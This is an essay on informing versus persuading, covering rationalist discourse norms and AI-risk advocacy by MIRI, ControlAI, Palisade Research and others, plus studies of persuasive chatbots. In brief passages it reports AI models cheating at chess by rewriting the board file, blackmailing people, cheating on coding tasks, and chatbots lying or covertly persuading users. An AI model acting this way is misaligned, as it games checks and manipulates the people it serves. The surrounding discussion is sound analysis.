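The most radical objection to "Informers and Persuaders" came from a commenter in 2009 who saw no real difference between the two types. The commenter argued that all communication changes something in another person's brain, and that Informers and Persuaders differ only in what change they want, in whom they want it, and how effective they are willing to be. On this view, an informer who is uncertain should use every available persuasive tool to make the audience uncertain too, and one who is certain but takes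 care to seem fair is wasting time on displays of status. The commenter suspected that conscientious people hold back from persuasion because they think of themselves as low in status, and so leave it to people who don't see themselves that way.

Every message changes something, but that doesn't make all the changes alike. In the diamond auction, both sheets of paper might convince the buyer, but only the inquirer's conclusion would have been different if the signs had been different. Someone who uses every persuasive tool to spread uncertainty is closer to the arguer, because they would try just as hard to make a listener with decisive evidence uncertain.

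A LessWrong commenter distinguished informing from persuading more exactly in 2019, in a discussion of *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences*, a post about whether a claim's likely effects are a reason not to make it. For the commenter, informing means giving an audience "information that they can use to think with", while persuading, in the sense the commenter objected to, means trying to control their conclusion. Using language the audience will understand counts as informing.

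The test case was a proposal never to mention a true implication. Suppose advanced AI threatens human survival, and this makes fighting global warming less valuable than people otherwise think. Many listeners care deeply about global warming, and if they hear this implication, they may reject the claim about AI to avoid it. A speaker who cares more about listeners' beliefs on AI might therefore not mention it.

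The commenter called this a marketing algorithm, because by the same reasoning a soft-drink company would avoid mentioning anything that might upset people loyal to a rival brand. The method works whether or not the favoured claim is true. The case also shows how informing differs from following the rule about wrong directions. Under that rule, the speaker should stay silent, because they expect the true implication to make listeners less accurate about AI. An informer would state the implication and explain why it is no reason to doubt the danger.

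Another participant defended the silence, arguing that leaving out an argument because it will trigger a predictable mistake is very different from leaving it out because it would rightly count against one's side. The participant added that neither is what people usually mean by psychological manipulation. The critic accepted this second point and replaced "psychologically manipulate" with "persuade" in the original comment. The two motives do differ, but the speaker has to decide which one applies. Someone who reported only the coin flips that landed heads could sincerely say that listeners tend to make too much of tails.

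#### A speaker who is certain and right

The 2009 objection is stronger when the speaker is both certain and right, because steering people to a true conclusion seems to help them.

An informer in this position doesn't need to feign balance, which partly answers the objection. Yudkowsky's Informer wants readers to see the evidence added up correctly, and when nearly all of it points one way, the total will too. The objection is a good argument against pretending that a settled question is open, but the norm doesn't require that.

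It works less well as a defence of steering. A speaker who is wrong can feel just as certain as one who is right and would use the same tools, so listeners who give in to those tools have no protection against a mistaken speaker. They also don't learn the reasons for the claim, so they can't tell when new facts should change their minds. And they may know something the speaker doesn't, which the 2019 commenter thought more likely with a larger audience. The commenter also asked how anyone who believes that other people can't follow arguments had become able to follow them.

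*Deep Honesty* adds a practical drawback. Capable people are especially good at spotting a sales pitch and have little reason to tell the speaker when they do, so the speaker loses their attention without finding out why.

Still, these are reasons why informing usually works better, and they allow exceptions. The 2019 commenter conceded that it might be right to work around the defences of someone who is not an "epistemic peer" (roughly, an equal in reasoning), as long as the speaker keeps track of the distortion. Another participant pointed out that the norm would then not cover most of the public. The commenter replied that the distinction is fuzzy, and that working around one person's biases in conversation is more excusable than doing it in writing addressed to the world. The other participant leaned the opposite way, since a private conversation allows time to clear up misunderstandings.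 They did not settle the disagreement. The concession is large, because a speaker who is sure of being right will be tempted to see anyone who disagrees as less than a peer.

#### A speaker attached to a method

A different commenter in 2009 doubted that pure Informers could exist, arguing that even people with no attachment to any theory are attached to their way of finding the truth. For example, a Keynesian and an Austrian-school economist might both be willing to give up their theories but not their methods. Many Austrian economists trust deduction from basic premises about human action more than statistics. One of them could leave out a statistical study in good faith, thinking it worthless, and a Keynesian reader would see filtered evidence.

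This objection defeats the Informer as Yudkowsky defined it if "no attachment" has to include methods, because nobody can weigh evidence without some view of what counts as evidence. The more modest norm still holds, because the economist can say which kinds of study the argument leaves out and why, so that readers who trust statistics know where to look for the rest. They may still disagree about economics, but not because anyone has concealed anything.

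### What persuading does to the writer

The case against persuading has so far concerned its effects on readers, but Yudkowsky meant *The Bottom Line* mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. His example is a driver who hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car might be fine, even though those reasons won't make the brakes any safer.

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham came to a similar worry through his own writing. In *Persuade xor Discover*, Graham (2009) compares two versions of a paragraph on why American labour unions have shrunk. He argues in both that the courage of early union organisers can't explain the unions' success, because that would mean today's leaders are inferior people. In the original, he mocks the idea that our ancestors were giants. The rewritten version is much more agreeable to readers who like unions,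 because he praises the early organisers' heroism and says that today's leaders would rise to the same challenge.

Graham believed every word of the second version but preferred the first. The argument requires only that the leaders were equally brave, so praising their bravery is padding to protect readers' feelings. He feared that a writer who adds such padding begins to confuse it with the ideas. He also worried that he would start to avoid, without noticing, ideas that would be hard to sell. Surprising ideas are hard to notice when they first appear, and readers resist them most.

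Graham is describing only how his own mind works, and his claim that persuading and discovering are "diametrically opposed" goes too far. Trying to convince a knowledgeable sceptic can reveal holes in an argument that the writer had missed. Graham partly admits this when he says he writes to persuade a hypothetical reader with no biases. The danger he describes comes from choosing to accommodate readers' biases, and it exists even when every sentence is true.

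### The norm as a written rule

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Its guide contains the norm almost in Yudkowsky's terms: "Aim to inform, rather than persuade." The moderators list this among the things they encourage, while the rules they enforce include a ban on misleading or manipulating people. They also advise anyone advertising a job to mention its drawbacks and not try to sell it. In the same guide, they recommend emphasising action items to make a post more likely to have its intended impact, so informing evidently doesn't rule out wanting readers to do something. LessWrong has a similar guideline for its front page, which is to explain rather than persuade.

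Two longer lists appeared in 2023, both for the rationalist community, the readers and writers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong who wanted to practise better reasoning. Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* has ten guidelines, including not saying straightforwardly false things, separating what one observed from what one inferred, and making clear how confident one is. Sabien presents them as things that good communicators already do much more often than other people. Someone who followed them would find it hard to persuade by bluster, but could still report only the coin flips that came up heads.

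Rob Bensinger wrote his own list because Sabien's did not quite match his idea of the basics. Bensinger's list comes closer to the norm of informing. He asks people never to steer others towards less accurate beliefs, and to approach them with an attitude of "informing and empowering" them to do what they want. He also advises against winning arguments with what he calls symmetric weapons, which work equally well whether the person using them is right or wrong. This is a good answer to the commenter who wanted informers to use every persuasive tool, because many of those tools are symmetric, while a sound argument that includes the contrary evidence works better for someone who is right.

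Davis criticised both lists for offering habits instead of principles. He thought presenting one style of discussion as the rationalist one was as odd as calling one motor a "physicist motor", when all motors obey the laws of physics. He granted that most of Bensinger's points follow from the laws of reasoning, but thought that the advice to show goodwill and reward people for changing their minds does not. He also defended adversarial debate. Each side in a trial searches for evidence with a bias, but the biases oppose each other, while people in a friendly conversation may miss an error that an opponent would have caught. Bensinger agreed that goodwill looked a little out of place on his list. He still suspected that it mattered for reaching the truth, though he couldn't say exactly why.

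Davis's remark about motives is more damaging to the norm of informing. A group may declare that it only wants everyone's beliefs to be accurate, but "anyone could just say that." Persuaders can profess a rule against persuasion as easily as they can adopt a dry style, and they have good reason to. Moderators can't see whether a writer wanted to inform, but a knowledgeable reader can point out the tails that the writer left out.

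There is little sign that any of these rules came from "Informers and Persuaders". The post drew about twenty comments in 2009, several of them about whether cryptography papers are unusually playful and why academics don't change their default font. Other posts on the subject had a more visible reception. On the *Filtered Evidence* topic page, Yudkowsky's 2007 post has 132 points from readers' votes, and a sequel by Davis, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), has 325. Dozens of later posts and comments, including Bensinger's list, link to *Meta-Honesty*, the latest from 2026. Sabien names Yudkowsky as one of the twelve communicators whose habits he set out to describe, which shows a debt to Yudkowsky's writing in general. The EA Forum gives no source for its line about informing. The line comes just after a definition of "scout mindset", a term the writer Julia Galef popularised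 for wanting to see what is there rather than wanting one's side to win, and she may be a likelier source.

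## Informing and persuading in AI-risk advocacy

The norm of communicating to inform is fairly easy to follow when little depends on what the listener decides. It is harder for AI-risk advocates, who try to convince people that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that they should act. Many advocates think AI may kill everyone, and a slightly one-sided account of the evidence can seem minor by comparison. They also want action, so a lawmaker who understood the danger perfectly but did nothing would satisfy an Informer but not an advocate. And many advocates come from the rationalist community, where people distrust the ordinary tools of campaigning.

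### Saying plainly what one believes

In 2024 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced that it would prioritize policy and communications over technical research on making AI safe. Its communications manager explained the approach in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI wants "to convince major powers" to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, so it is a Persuader by the definitions in the 2009 post, and it plans to persuade people by being blunt.

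Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic, to save up credibility, and to stay within the Overton window (the range of opinions that politicians can hold without seeming extreme). The manager rejected this advice, arguing that plenty of other groups already offer a watered-down message, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate measures as drastic as MIRI wants.

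All three are reasons to expect candour to work, and the manager says MIRI chose it because it had "the best chance of real success". That leaves open whether MIRI would stay candid if candour stopped working.

The motive for candour may matter less than it seems, because someone who is candid for tactical reasons still tells listeners what conclusion they are arguing for, and listeners can allow for that. But candour doesn't show them the evidence on the other side. The clever arguer in Yudkowsky's auction could announce "I want you to buy box B" and still mention only the signs that favour it. Other parts of MIRI's plan do more to protect listeners. MIRI looks for writers who "restrict themselves to valid arguments", and wants to keep talking to very technical audiences because they can hold it to a high standard. It also planned an online reference for the complications that a short popular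 book would have to leave out.

That book appeared in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Before publication, Soares (2025) argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people respond well to blunt warnings, citing early reactions to the book. He also explained how filtered this evidence was. Famous people they emailed cold mostly didn't reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. But of the seven national security professionals he thought they had approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also tended to respond well. Soares admitted that their table of attempts had "quickly devolved into chaos", so he may have forgotten some failures.

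By describing the refusals, Soares did what the speaker in the coin example failed to do. The evidence is still limited. A LessWrong moderator who featured the post found it "only moderately convincing" because so much depended on how the authors had collected the endorsements. Praise for a book also doesn't show that blunt warnings change policy. Another commenter thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023.

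He advises speakers not to seem ashamed of their beliefs, arguing that people pick up on social cues and that visible shame encourages them to dismiss what they hear. He also suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers don't. A confident manner works just as well for a false belief, which makes it a symmetric weapon in Bensinger's sense. The appeal to experts is better because their agreement is some evidence, but the listener doesn't learn from the question how divided the experts are.

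A commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so, because people then feel less free to ask for reasons. The commenter had once given a talk meant more to explain than to persuade, and had hoped the audience would push back. This didn't come across, and someone later criticised the talk for presenting strange beliefs as obvious. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He wanted advocates to start from what they were sure of, such as that it is reckless to build superintelligence with little idea of how it works.

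Candid people with different views will also say different things. One participant, speaking for those who put the risk nearer 25% than 90%, said they could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without adding what kind of stop they wanted, because a badly designed one might make matters worse. The participant compared an unqualified call to stop with that of Iranian leftists who had confidently called for the Shah's regime to end.

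### Alfour's briefings

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for speaking plainly about extinction. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) divides advocacy into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. Alfour says ControlAI skips persuasion, which he calls "literally the easiest step", because people care about staying alive once they hear of the danger. Policy experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. But in little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

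Alfour can skip persuasion partly because he defines it as getting people to care. A commenter pointed out that the word usually means convincing someone that a claim is true, and lawmakers who had never heard of superintelligence presumably needed some of that. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, as opposed to manipulating them by deception. A good briefing would count as persuasion in Simon's sense. Whether it also informs depends on what the lawmakers hear about the experts who disagree. Alfour says the evidence he shares most often is a statement on extinction risk signed by AI company chiefs and leading academics, but he doesn't mention presenting the other side.

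One critic also questioned the figures, counting only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112; the rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money, lawmakers must accept the worldview behind it.

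Alfour replied that he was only trying to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, not to measure ControlAI's impact. The figures support that narrower claim. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* also credits the campaign with two later debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party Commons amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency.

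### Framing the danger for the audience

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, argued in February 2025 that advocates should use persuasion and framing deliberately. Framing changes which of a person's existing concerns they apply to an issue, and it need not tell them anything new. The best argument for it is that the public already wants much of what advocates want, for its own reasons. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polls in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 80% of Americans want rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slow development. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that traditional advocates may have to give up some control of their message to make use of this public support.

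A frame can be honest, as when an advocate who worries about both jobs and extinction discusses jobs with a trade union. But a frame that hides the real reason for a request is a problem, because listeners then can't judge whether the request makes sense. Soares gives the example of someone who fears superintelligence but tells officials that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. At one dinner with an elected official, Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest remark any of them made was about AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

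Soares also blames timid framing for the governor's veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have survived. Soares thought politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, since nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations. He also recalls telling the drafters that a more explicit bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allows that this may be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he was willing to accept a lower chance of passage for the sake of candour.

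Alfour's own group, ControlAI, is an example of how framing can damage trust. Before it concentrated on extinction, it campaigned against deepfakes. A critic commenting on Alfour's 2026 post called that campaign misleading, accused it of cherry-picking statistics, and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said that a longer report contained the arguments. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the motive, which is a problem for any group that moves from one danger to another while asking for similar restrictions.

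### Palisade Research and its test audiences

Some people in the community are wary of persuasion even when they share the cause. Palisade Research runs experiments on AI models and presents the results to the public. In a discussion of its 2026 fundraiser, one participant described Palisade as "trying to persuade people of stuff" and called that fraught. Another, who usually opposes organisations that persuade, thought Palisade took the gentler approach of asking people how they think, offering information they would find useful, and leaving the rest to their curiosity.

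A member of Palisade rejected this flattering description. In 2025 the group had held about 65 test sessions with small groups of paid participants, mostly local college students and people from survey sites. Staff explained the AI situation as they understood it, noted what confused people, and tried again with a new group. The sessions began as loosely structured conversations, but later ones were often presentations that staff had planned almost sentence by sentence. Participants could interrupt and object, but only about three of the sessions followed their questions throughout. Palisade wanted to learn which misunderstandings were common so that it could address them in videos and similar material.

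An advertiser could run almost the same sessions. The staff are improving an explanation if they keep a sentence because it helps more people understand the claim, including what might be wrong with it, but they are improving a pitch if they keep it because more people agree. These must be hard to separate in practice, since staff who are sure they are right will tend to see disagreement as a sign of confusion.

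Another participant argued that anyone who knew Palisade's views could roughly guess its results, which made the work look like motivated research. The Palisade member pointed to scientists who suspect that cigarettes cause cancer. Such scientists want to show the link, and outsiders can predict what they will find, but good scientists still report negative results and avoid overstating positive ones. The member had expected some models to cheat at chess by rewriting the file that recorded the board, but could not predict which ones would, and some cheated in other ways. Palisade publishes its transcripts and code, and says it does not consider current models dangerous in the way it fears most.

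This is a good answer to the charge that Palisade writes its conclusion first, but it leaves a smaller worry about which experiments the group decides to run. A reader can check every transcript and still not know how models behave in situations Palisade had no reason to test. But Palisade is open about its views, so readers at least know which way its choice of experiments is likely to lean.

### The parables in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

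Yudkowsky's book is hard to judge by his 2009 standard, under which an Informer may use stories to convey details but not to stir emotion about a simple fact. The book's central claim is factual: if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that nearly every chapter of the book either opens with an allegory or is fiction, and that one of its three parts is entirely a story about an invented AI called Sable. In the chapter with the main argument, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and over 1,400 on an imaginary company that trains an AI named Mink, but effectively no empirical research. They say this makes the book hard to answer because it never sets out its premises clearly. They have an interest in the matter, since they founded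 Mechanize, a company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world. But their complaint is close to the one Hanson and Yvain made in 2009.

A defender on the EA Forum replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. "Logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools," the defender wrote. That is true, but it supports using a parable only if the reasoning the parable illustrates is sound. Yudkowsky and Soares supplied some empirical material in an online appendix, including cases of AI models blackmailing people and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour looks human rather than alien.

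The parables differ in how well they meet the standard. The Sable story can show readers how a computer program might threaten people at all, which suits a story, but not how likely this is, a limit of fiction that Yudkowsky admitted in 2009. A passage about dragons in the appendix does worse. To answer the objection that AI may improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people trying to enslave young dragons, which grow up, nod to one another and roast their captors, whether they grew quickly or slowly. But critics who trust in gradual progress expect problems to show up early enough to fix, and in the story Yudkowsky and Soares assume that they won't.

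Barnett and colleagues use the same device. They compare being suspicious of friendly AI models to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. This vivid comparison persuades because readers already know a great deal about colleagues. The two sides disagree about whether anyone knows as much about AI models.

### A chatbot for changing minds

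Mikhail Samin talked about the danger of AI with people ranging from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament. He listened to their questions to find out what information they lacked, then explained it in a form they would find intuitive. He later tried to automate these one-to-one explanations with a chatbot, which he presents in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025). The method sounds like an Informer's, but the title describes a Persuader's result.

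The rating scale also measures persuasion. After a message, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, with answers ranging from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". Samin reports 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. One person who gave a zero explained that they were already convinced. That person might have learned a lot from the chatbot and still had no reason to give a higher score, while someone persuaded of something false could have given the highest. The ratings are also weak evidence of persuasion, because they were self-reported and there was no comparison group.

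People are also poor judges of whether a chatbot has informed them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for it or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it. Telling a model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A similar restriction might make Samin's chatbot more trustworthy, though the chatbot could still choose accurate facts selectively.

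Advocates with good evidence may lose little by not trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested versions of a chatbot on people who believed a conspiracy theory. The chatbot reduced belief about as well when told to inform as when told to persuade, and it also worked about as well when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. It was much less effective only when told to persuade without facts and arguments. The informing version was not neutral, however, since it still gave counterarguments, and most of the evidence is against many popular conspiracy theories.

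Openness reduced persuasion more in an experiment on British policy questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 when participants saw no notice, and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. When participants also saw its instructions, including the order to conceal its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The experiment can't show whether they minded the purpose or the attempt to hide it, because the disclosure revealed both. But it suggests that an advocate who conceals a purpose risks losing influence and approval if the audience finds out.

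Covert persuasion may have little effect even while it stays hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

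This doesn't prove that openness itself persuades. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so its users may have seen far fewer arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude instead that experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of persuasive AI, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign outside experiments of the persuasive power that the studies report. Samin's chatbot, too, can only reach people who choose to talk to it about AI. To find out whether it informs them, he could ask them afterwards to state the best objections to its case, and not count it as a failure if someone with good reasons for doubt still doubted.
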